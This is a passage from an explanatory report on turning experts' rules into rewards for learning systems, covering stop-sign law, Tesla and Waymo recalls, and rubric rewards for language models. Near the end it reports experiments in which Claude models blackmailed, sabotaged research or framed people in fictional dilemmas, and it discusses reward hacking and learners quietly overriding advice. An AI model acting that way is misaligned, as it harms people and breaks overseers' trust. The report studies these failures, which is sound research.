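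Because the policy's own opinion has no uncertainty, the calculation reduces to a simple rule about odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-d}{1-b}$$

Here the odds of entering the hole were 1 to 3. The advice halves them to 1 to 6, a probability of 0.143. At the stop sign, suppose the car is equally likely to stop or roll, and the driver rates "stopped at the line" +2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Belief is then 0.8, the odds of stopping rise from even to 5 to 1, and the probability becomes 0.83. But the probability of rolling is still 0.5, so once both are divided by their total, the car stops only 63% of the time. If the driver also rates "over the line without stopping" −2, the figure rises to 83%. Rating the bad option as well as the good one therefore makes the advice more effective, though a driver would not know this from the scale.

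With no uncertainty, a rating of −2 reduces the action's probability to zero. By this formula, the learner would never try the action, so it could never find out if the adviser was wrong.

Dagenais and David think people struggle to put a number on their own uncertainty, so they recommend that a program calculate it. On the lake, they use the distance between the adviser and the cell. The hole at [1,1] is three steps from the adviser's corner, out of a maximum of six, so the uncertainty is 0.5. Distance is a reasonable measure for someone looking out over a lake, but a driver knows the stop-sign rule equally well for every stop sign. A different task needs a different measure, and whoever chooses it decides how much weight the expert's advice gets.

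*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) applied the method to software engineering and tested it on a 12 × 12 lake. The adviser was either a program that knew the whole map or one of the two researchers, who also had full information. The table gives the average number of times the car reached the goal in 10,000 attempts, which was 698 without advice.

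| Uncertainty assigned to the advice | Program, all cells | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Ratings for about 14 of the 144 cells were almost as useful as ratings for all of them, as long as the method gave the ratings full weight. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or higher, the differences from the car without advice were no longer statistically significant.

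Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain guidance helps. However, the advisers in this experiment knew the map, and the researchers set the uncertainty by hand. The lower rows therefore show what happens when a learner gives less weight to well-informed advice, and the formula already implies that the advice will then help less. Recording uncertainty is meant to limit the damage from advice that may be wrong, and testing that would require advisers who make mistakes.

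### Language models that judge or write rewards

With a language model, the expert can write ordinary sentences. In an early example, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to judge behaviour. The user describes the objective once, in words or with a few examples. After each training episode, a program summarises the outcome as text and asks GPT-3 whether it meets the objective. The learner receives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

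In one task, a game, the learner accepts or rejects a proposed division of money. A single example with a short explanation was enough to judge accurately whether the learner had acted as the user wanted. Without the explanation, accuracy dropped by about 32% on average. In a pilot study, ten people rated the trained agent as closer to their objective than an agent trained for a different objective (p < 0.001), which is not a demanding comparison.

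For the stop rule, the question would be "Did the car stop fully at every stop sign?" The model can answer only from the summary, so a programmer has to make sure the summary records whether the wheels came to rest, as with the features of a state. If the car drives past twelve signs, a single "no" also doesn't identify the sign where the car went wrong.

More recent methods have the model write the reward function as program code. Qian and colleagues study this for tasks that consist of subtasks. In one of their simulations, a robot carries apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between the two and keep away from a stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg. The first instruction depends on what the robot delivered last, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot capture it. The same is true of the nursing robot's rule about keeping to one arm.

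Qian and colleagues therefore ask a language model, GPT-4o, for two types of reward function. The high-level type scores the choice of the next subtask and can take the previous subtask into account. The low-level type scores single actions and can take the current subtask into account. At a stop sign, the subtasks could be "stop at the line" and "cross the junction", and the high-level function could penalise choosing to cross unless the previous subtask was to stop. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates of each type for every task. A program discarded those that did not run or used unavailable variables, and the researchers kept only policies that still completed the task.

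Among the remaining policies, those with two reward functions followed the instructions much more often than those with one. In the apples-and-eggs task, 62.5% of the policies with two functions reached the best possible combined score for the task and the instructions, compared with none of the policies with one. In a simulated rescue mission, where the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, the figures were 69% and 12.5%. In a salad-making task with a preferred order of chopping, they were 93% and 10%.

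A single function could express the chopping order only through complicated code about the positions of ingredients, and just one candidate got it right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably write such code more reliably, but no model can make a reward depend on information that the reward function doesn't receive. The comparison also somewhat favours the two-function method, because somebody had already divided the expert's wishes into what to do next and how to do it. Its prompts gave separate instructions for these two levels, while the other prompts combined them.

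The single-function version of the stool instruction penalised closeness to the stool only in the step when the robot picked up or put down an object, not on the way there. The code ran without an error message. The robot could do its job, but it kept away from the stool less well than robots given no instruction (−35 against −23 on the researchers' own score, where 0 is perfect).

People without special expertise could see such failures. Qian and colleagues showed 30 of them videos from the rescue and salad tasks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each agent followed the written instruction. For the chopping order, the average rating was 4.47 with two functions and 1.70 with one. For delivering one type of supply at a time, it was 4.76 with two and 2.42 with one.

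### Choosing between outcomes

Even when the code refers to the right things, its weights can be wrong, and language models seem to share people's difficulty in judging how weights add up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid asking for weights in their method, EARS. Two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. A program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two of these features. The model reads a written objective and picks the better outcome in each pair, and a linear program finds weights that fit these choices.

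For the car, the features might be rolling stops and minutes of travel. The model would compare a 22-minute trip with one rolling stop to a 25-minute trip with none. If the objective includes "stop fully at all stop signs", the second trip should score higher, so the penalty for a rolling stop has to exceed the penalty for three extra minutes of travel.

The researchers compared EARS with a direct request for a reward function, giving the language model, Gemini 3, the same written objective both times. They scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure from −1 to 1 that Muslimani and colleagues proposed for checking reward functions. One task was to give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, with an emphasis on avoiding health risks. On this task, the direct request scored 0.27 on average and EARS scored 0.85. Even with an extremely specific description, the direct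 request scored only 0.21, compared with 0.16 with no description.

The results for highway driving were less encouraging. When the objective was only to maximise average speed, both methods scored at least 0.94. When it also included safe distances between vehicles, neither scored above 0.27, and EARS did worse than the direct request with the more realistic of two descriptions. Each average comes from only three runs. No person wrote an objective or compared outcomes. A language model derived the objectives from the reward functions that the methods were supposed to recover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

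Shi and Knox describe a procedure in which a human expert could make the comparisons. It begins with a list of objectives in words, and the expert explains why each one matters. For example, the reason to "avoid traffic" is to save time, and the reason to "drive safely" is to avoid collisions and discomfort. The expert then looks for something measurable to represent each of these deeper objectives, such as trip time in seconds. An algorithm uses a diagram of what causes what to remove redundant measures. It can leave out a measure if the remaining ones cover all of its direct causes.

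The weights come from the expert's answers to "would you rather" questions. Suppose only two measures remain, rolling stops and minutes, and the designer assumes that avoiding one rolling stop is worth at most 60 extra minutes. The first question is whether the expert would accept a trip 30 minutes longer to avoid a rolling stop. If the answer is no, the value lies between 0 and 30 minutes, and the next question uses 15. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to less than a minute.

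With more measures, the range becomes a region with many dimensions, and each answer cuts away part of it. Shi and Knox use existing methods that choose each question so that the cut passes near the region's centre. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures, and greater precision requires only a few more questions per measure. They have not tested the procedure on people or in simulation.

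Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also makes mistakes hard to notice. Suppose a rolling stop is really worth 20 minutes to the expert, who answers yes to the first question by mistake. The range becomes 30 to 60 minutes. The expert correctly answers no to every later question, and the procedure settles on 30 minutes without any sign of a problem. A method that repeated some questions would need more of the expert's time but could detect the mistake.

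The stop rule also fits this procedure badly. An expert who would never accept a rolling stop says yes to every question, so the result approaches 60 minutes, the designer's arbitrary limit. If the expert explains that stopping is meant to avoid collisions, the rule may disappear from the reward, because stopping at an empty junction does not help a car minimise time or collisions. Leaving out the rule follows the textbook advice to reward what a system achieves and not how, but an instructor who says "stop fully" may want the car to stop whether or not another car is coming.

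### Advice that changes the plan directly

In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the country's Ministry of Health and its Public Health Institute on where to upgrade health posts. The measurable aim is to have as many people as possible within two hours' walk of an upgraded post. Officials also give advice in words, based on what they know about terrain, local politics and health in particular districts. Trabelsi and colleagues think that writing a separate numerical reward for each piece of this advice would be a practical bottleneck, so their system does not use such rewards.

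The system first drafts a plan using a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the location that would serve the most additional people. A language model then reads the plan and the expert's advice and proposes how many posts each district should get, moving at most two posts at a time. The algorithm finds good locations within those districts, the model receives a report on what changed, and the cycle repeats.

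Two settings, α and β, limit how far the advice can reduce coverage. If there is money for ten posts, α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the first five posts chosen must each serve at least 80% as many additional people as the best location available at that point. The plan is then guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage, which is 33% here. The guarantee is 63% when both settings are 1, and zero when α is 0.

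In tests with population data from three regions, plans that followed the advice more closely served fewer people. Trabelsi and colleagues defend this by arguing that experts may have good reasons to favour a district with poor health. They also report that coverage never fell below the guaranteed level when they compared verbal with numerical feedback to the model, but that level was zero because they had set α to 0.

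Gemini 2.5 Pro, not real experts, wrote the 20 sentences of advice used in these tests, including deliberate contradictions. It also wrote the function that scored how well a plan followed the advice, so the method avoids numerical scores while planning but is evaluated with them. In this evaluation, one language model interprets the advice and a closely related one carries it out. The tests show that the system can follow advice as a language model interprets it, but only officials could judge whether that interpretation is right.

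The same design could work for a car's route. An algorithm would compute the fastest drive, a language model would insert a stop at every stop sign, and the algorithm would adjust the rest. The design suits plans that people can inspect before acting on them. A learner that must react within a fraction of a second still needs the rule built into its rewards, policy or permitted actions.

### Who could notice a wrong translation?

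Each translation method can lose the expert's meaning at a different point, and the person who knows what the rule means often can't see the loss.

| Route | What the expert supplies | Possible error at the stop sign | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | A program or formula | It forbids accelerating but allows coasting | Someone who reads the language and knows the state variables |
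| English translated into a formal rule | A sentence | The translation loses a "not" | Someone who reads the formal language |
| Opinion with uncertainty | A rating from −2 to +2 | The program treats a certain rule as doubtful | The designer who chose the measure of uncertainty |
| Language model as judge | A description | The summary omits whether the wheels came to rest | Anyone who reads the summary |
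| Reward code from a language model | A description | The penalty applies in the wrong step | A programmer, or anyone who watches the car |
| Comparisons by a language model | A written objective | The model trades a rolling stop for three minutes | The expert, if somebody shows them the pairs |
| Comparisons by the expert | Explanations and choices | One slip excludes the right weight | Nobody, unless the expert answers a question twice |
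| Changes to a plan | Advice in sentences | The plan leaves out a sign | The expert who inspects the plan |

Automatic checks find code that doesn't run, but most of these errors produce code that does. For a driving instructor, the easiest evidence to use is the car's behaviour, and the ratings that Qian and colleagues collected suggest that people need no technical background to judge it. But this evidence comes only after the car has been trained, and it covers only the situations in the videos. If the car happens to stop for cross traffic at every sign in a recording, the instructor can't tell a missing rule from a correct one.

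Some of the intermediate steps are also in ordinary language, so an expert could check them earlier. An instructor who read a drive's summary would notice that it left out whether the car had stopped. They could also read twenty of the pairs a language model had judged and object to the first in which it accepted a rolling stop to save three minutes. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this kind of check with domain experts.

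## What does a plain rule such as "stop at stop signs" leave out?

An exact translation of a driving instructor's rule can still be incomplete, because the instructor leaves out whatever any learner driver already knows. The instructor doesn't explain what stopping is and rarely mentions police officers. A program lacks this background unless somebody supplies it. Traffic law gives an idea of how much there is to supply, since legislators have had to write it down.

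### The rule in full

*RCW 46.61.190*, Washington State's law on stop signs, requires drivers to stop at the marked line. If there is no line, they must stop before the crosswalk on the near side, and if there is no crosswalk either, at the last place before the other road where they can see approaching traffic. They must then yield to any vehicle in the intersection, or to one approaching "so closely as to constitute an immediate hazard". A driver who stops at the line and then pulls out in front of a truck breaks the law even though they followed the instructor's rule to "stop at stop signs".

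Another section, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.04.565 Stop* (2023), defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement" and sets no minimum duration. The New York State Senate's *Section 146 Stop* (2014) uses the same words. The definition is clear enough to a person watching the wheels, but a program has only measurements of speed. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² to a standstill and then immediately accelerates at 2 m/s². Its speed is below 0.1 mph (about 4.5 cm per second) for only 0.04 seconds. A program that checks the speed ten times a second and counts anything below 0.1 mph as stopped will miss this stop more often than not. If the designer raises the limit to 1 mph, the program will catch the stop, but it will also accept a car that slows to 0.9 mph and never stops. Making the car stand still for a full second avoids both errors, but it adds a requirement that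 neither the instructor nor the legislature set.

The plain rule also leaves out where the car must stop. The temporal-logic formula for the rule forbids a car that has come within 20 metres of the sign from crossing the line until it has stopped. If the car stops behind another car 15 metres from the line, that stop satisfies the formula, and the car may then cross the line without stopping again. Drivers in Washington have to stop at the line itself, so the formula's term "stopped" should be true only there.

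Where there is no line or crosswalk, the right place to stop in Washington depends on what the driver can see, so a hedge or a parked van can change it. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 22450* (2024), drivers in that situation must stop at the entrance to the intersecting roadway, whatever the view. Knox and colleagues think regional differences might require several reward functions, or one that takes the region as an input.

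The plain rule also leaves out exceptions. A police officer, authorised flagger or firefighter directing traffic can overrule the sign. Cyclists may treat a stop sign as a yield sign, except at a railway crossing or when the "sign" is the stop signal on a school bus. Emergency vehicles have their own exception, which is part of the general duty to obey traffic signs, reproduced in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5354*. Drivers must also sometimes stop where there is no stop sign. The Washington State Legislature requires drivers who approach traffic lights without power to treat the intersection as an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop. Someone who translated only the section on stop signs would miss both the exception for emergency vehicles and the rule for traffic lights without power.

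### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software a feature called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, about 9 km/h. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the feature was switched on in the settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
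- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla describes the feature as "designed to allow" rolling stops, so the behaviour was a design choice, not something the car learned by copying human drivers or by exploiting a loophole in a learned reward function.

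After two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, Tesla decided in January 2022 to recall all 53,822 vehicles with the feature and disable it through a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that the feature was safe, because the recall report doesn't state how often cars used it. NHTSA's letter, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), gives a general reason for the recall, which is that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

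Tesla's conditions resemble Washington's rule for yield signs, where drivers must slow to a reasonable speed and stop if safety requires it. At a stop sign, drivers must stop even if they judge it unnecessary. In effect, the feature treated quiet all-way stops as yield signs, which Washington allows for cyclists but not for cars.

A reward function goes further than Tesla's feature because it weighs the time saved against the risk of a collision at every stop. In this invented example, a full stop takes 3 seconds longer than a rolling one, each second is normally worth 1 to the passenger, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000,000. Rolling through an empty intersection adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, so the expected penalty is 1. The added chance is two in a million if one road has a 35 mph limit, and one in ten thousand if a pedestrian is nearby. A second is worth 0.2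 to a passenger with plenty of time and 50 to one in a great hurry. Tesla's other conditions are met in every case.

| Situation | Expected cost of rolling | Value of time saved | Calculated trade-off | Tesla's feature | "Always stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty intersection | 1 | 3 | Roll | Roll | Stop |
| Empty, passenger with plenty of time | 1 | 0.6 | Stop | Roll | Stop |
| Empty, one road with a 35 mph limit | 2 | 3 | Roll | Stop | Stop |
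| Pedestrian nearby | 100 | 3 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian nearby, passenger in a great hurry | 100 | 150 | Roll | Stop | Stop |

In the last row, the trade-off makes the car roll past a pedestrian because the passenger is late. Tesla's feature would never do this, because it rolls through a stop sign only when every condition is met, however late the passenger is. The feature follows a rule with a fixed exception, and that exception made it unacceptable.

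A designer could bring the trade-off closer to the categorical rule by adding a penalty for every rolling stop. A penalty above 50 would be enough for all five rows. But if a new passenger valued each second at 100, the car would roll past the pedestrian again until somebody raised the penalty above 200. The categorical rule needs none of these numbers. A designer can build it in by forbidding the action or, less reliably, by giving the advice a margin that the learned rewards must satisfy.

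Categorical rules are also easier to enforce. A police officer can see whether a car has stopped, but not the car's estimate of its collision risk. But stopping wastes a few seconds at every empty intersection.

### School buses and police officers

A car can break even a clear rule. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, slowed down or stopped for such buses, but some then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

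Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict with another sensible rule. Waymo had also designed its software not to impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. The priority-vehicle rule predated the fault, which began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over getting out of the way.

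An instructor could correctly have given both pieces of advice, "wait for school buses" and "don't block buses", but neither specifies which takes priority when they conflict. This gap did no visible harm until an apparently unrelated part of the software changed, so checking each rule separately would not have revealed it.

The new ranking does not seem to have solved the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more. Waymo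 says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*), so the problem may have become rarer.

One incident after the remedy had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

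In this case the car had the right rule and apparently the right ranking, but a person gave it the wrong answer about whether the rule applied, so better wording would not have helped. The investigations have yet to establish why the other incidents happened. Waymo's recall report describes the software's priorities but not how the company trained it, so the case isn't evidence for or against any particular method of teaching a car.

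Exceptions to a rule can also cause problems. In November 2026, Waymo also issued a recall over intersections where police officers or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

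If asked, an instructor would add the exception "obey police officers over signs and signals", but that leaves out how long an order lasts. When a truck blocks a human driver's view of an officer's raised hand, the driver assumes the order still applies. A program can do the same only if its state includes the last order it received, just as its state must also record whether the car has already stopped. Someone also has to decide when the order expires, since officers eventually leave.

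### Should a reward cover conduct at all?

Rivers also cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the figure is right, a fleet can do very well on the most important outcome and still break a rule about school buses. Many researchers would say a reward function should measure only the outcome. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which Knox and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig recommend designing performance measures around "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than how the designer thinks the system should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give almost the same advice in the standard text on reinforcement learning.

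The main theoretical objection to rewarding a system for following an expert's rules is that experts base their rules on situations they have met, and a learner may face others in which the rule does harm. In Knox and colleagues' survey of driving rewards, one reward penalised changing lanes. That is reasonable as a habit, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or another vehicle that is behaving unpredictably. Another reward encouraged greater distances from other vehicles, which usually goes with safe driving, but a learner that pursued it hard enough could wait for the road ahead to empty before moving off. The faster a system learns and the better it optimises, the more likely it is to find such cases.

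The objection is convincing for rules of thumb, which matter only because they usually lead to something else. It doesn't apply in the same way to rules that are requirements in themselves. Knox and colleagues list obeying the law among the things a driving reward may have to cover. On that view, a legal stop is part of what the car should achieve, so a reward for stopping measures an outcome. They also allow exceptions to the textbook advice if the designer justifies them thoughtfully, and a legal requirement is a fairly good justification.

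A designer could tell a strict rule from a rule of thumb by describing a situation in which breaking the rule has no bad effects and asking whether the expert would still object. A driving instructor would probably object to rolling through a stop sign at an empty intersection, because the law makes no exception for it, but wouldn't mind if a car left the centre of its lane to avoid an opening door. A nurse would insist on checking a patient's identity before giving medicine, even to a patient the nurse has known for weeks, but might readily give up a habit of trying the left arm first. Asking why a rule exists is less reliable, because an instructor might answer "to avoid collisions", which makes the stop rule look like a rule of thumb.

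Rules of thumb and requirements therefore need different methods. Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about effective behaviour into the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates, where experience can still correct it, as with the adviser's ratings on the frozen lake. Bonuses that a learner can unlearn and penalties that fade during training suit rules of thumb for the same reason. A requirement needs something that experience can't override, such as a forbidden action or a permanent term in the reward function. If a designer treats a legal duty as a rule of thumb, the car will stop obeying it as soon as disobeying earns more reward.

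This reply answers only part of the objection. Suppose a car is waiting at a stop line with a clear road ahead, and a truck behind it can't brake in time. The instructor would want the car to move even if an officer had signalled it to wait, so an order can have exceptions that nobody has listed. The designer can rank avoiding a collision above obeying the order, but that ranking also has to be right in situations nobody has imagined. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles shows how a seemingly good reason to move can override the duty to wait.

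### Finding out which advice the learner followed

If a learner may override advice, the person who gave it should be able to find out when this happens. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, call this advice-conformance verification. The learner has to report how far it followed the advice and, if possible, which parts it rejected. Otherwise people may see a system succeed and wrongly credit their advice.

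Their learner has a reward R from its environment and a second reward F, which a program derives from the adviser's preferences. It learns from the combination

$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + z(s)\,F(s)$$

The system also learns the weight z(s), adjusting it to do well on R. A weight of zero removes the advice in that state. In an invented example, R gives 0 for stopping at the line and 0.5 for rolling over it, because rolling saves time, while F gives 1 for stopping and −1 for rolling. With a weight of 1 in both states, the combined reward is 1 for stopping and −0.5 for rolling. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.1 for stopping and 0.4 for rolling, so it favours rolling despite the advice. The adviser, who sees only the finished car, cannot tell which weight it learned.

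Verma and colleagues make the change visible with a knockout tournament between states. The adviser sees pictures of two states and picks the better one, and the winners meet in further rounds until one remains. A program condenses the results into a "preference tree", with the overall winner at the top. The program then repeats the tournament from the same initial pairs, but uses the learner's combined reward to pick the winners. If the two trees differ substantially, the learner has departed from the advice.

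The researchers tried this on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to walk. In one test, the advice and the two trees all matched the environment's reward exactly. In the other, a person preferred pictures of the humanoid standing straight, which doesn't fit the reward for walking. The humanoid still earned close to the best possible reward, so an observer might have concluded that the advice had worked. The trees showed that the learner ranked bent postures above straight ones.

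Twenty people then looked at the two trees from the second test, and all of them recognised that the trees expressed different preferences. When the researchers told them that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the second favoured a bent one, 85% agreed. The question gave away the answer, and the study used only one pair of trees, so it is better evidence that people can spot a difference than that they can work out what it means.

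A knockout tournament of 64 states also compares only 63 of the 2,016 possible pairs. If a picture of a full stop is never compared with one of a rolling stop, the trees may not show that the learner has rejected the stop rule. The trees are also based on rewards for single states, and a higher reward for stopping doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

Checking the car's conduct would be a more direct way to test a rule about conduct. A program could drive the trained car past several thousand simulated stop signs and list each time it failed to stop fully, along with what took precedence, such as a flagger's signal or saving three seconds. An instructor could then object to the crossings made to save time. The list would still depend on the information the car was acting on. In Austin that January, it would have recorded a school bus without active signals.

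## How are experts' written rules used to train language models?

Language models take sentences as input, so an expert's rule can enter their training almost as written. A car, by contrast, can use the rule about stop signs only after somebody has connected the rule's words to speeds and distances. For a language model, the policy is the model's way of answering, the state is the *prompt* (whatever the user has written so far), and the action is the answer.

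Suppose a clinician gives a health chatbot the rule "if the symptoms could mean a heart attack, tell the person to call an ambulance at once". Developers can have a language model write example answers that follow the rule and train the chatbot to imitate them, which requires no reward values. They can also make the rule one criterion in a rubric, with points for each criterion, and have another model grade the chatbot's answers against the rubric. The grades then serve as rewards in training.

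### From principles to training examples

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trains them partly on written principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour the company wants, and they credit the document with "a crucial role in our training process". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, list the steps that lead from this document to one set of training examples:

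1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the message, with some guidance on quality.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

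Training then makes the model more likely to produce each rewritten answer, word by word. For the clinician's rule, the user might write that their father has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes and blames it on indigestion. The first answer might open with five possible causes, and the rewritten one would start by telling the user to call an ambulance. A clinician could read the text at every step and object to it, although in Anthropic's work Claude reviewed it.

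Kutasov and colleagues tested such training on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved. Data sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
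| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training on about ten thousand examples of good conduct in situations very similar to the test made surprisingly little difference. Examples whose answers also included reasoning about values worked far better. The ranking was similar when the researchers cut every data set to 8,000 conversations.

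Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the model could not simply have memorised what to do in the test. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

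Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from conversations. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized models on a limited set of scenarios.

The company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a more cautious assessment. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which show only that some training data generalises better than other data. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail largely to poor generalisation. Nearly all of the earlier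 safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test had the model act on its own with software tools. A chatbot that has learned to urge emergency care in conversation might likewise fail to do so when it sorts a clinic's emails.

These experiments are good evidence that written principles can change a model's behavior, but no clinician or other domain expert supplied the principles. They concerned general ethics, which the model's training data already covered extensively. A model might need more examples or explanation to learn a hospital's own rule about when to call a senior doctor.

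### From a criterion to a reward

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a fixed set of principles, and its judgements replace human labels. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as a forerunner of rubric rewards, which usually have separate criteria for every prompt. The main attraction of rubric rewards, described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), is that they extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

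Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic calculation. A grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the grader finds it met and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues use four labels with fixed weights: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). They word pitfalls positively, so an answer that avoids the mistake gets the 0.9.

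The following rubric and answers are invented, but the weights are theirs. The user asks about the father with pressure in his chest. Answer A says to call an ambulance because this could be a heart attack. Answer B says it could be a heart attack, tells the father to sit down and rest, and recommends seeing a doctor this week. Answer C says only "Call an ambulance now." Answer D suggests rest and an antacid.

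| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that it could be a heart attack | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the father to sit down and rest | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids home remedies for indigestion | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Reward* | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Answer B breaks the clinician's rule and could cost the father his life, yet it gets the same reward as answer C, which follows the rule. The training algorithm then makes this worse. Gunjal and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

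$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four rewards average 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so answer A gets 1.1, B and C each get 0.27, and D gets −1.6. Training makes answers with positive results more likely in future and those with negative results less likely, so training on this group would encourage the model to tell people with a possible heart attack to see a doctor this week.

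Unlike the reward for staying at the water in Hungry-Thirsty, a rubric reward comes only once, after the complete answer. But the criteria's weights still add up, so four Optional criteria, worth 1.2 together, outweigh the single Essential one. To ensure that nothing could make up for leaving out the ambulance, the clinician's criterion would need more weight than all the others combined.

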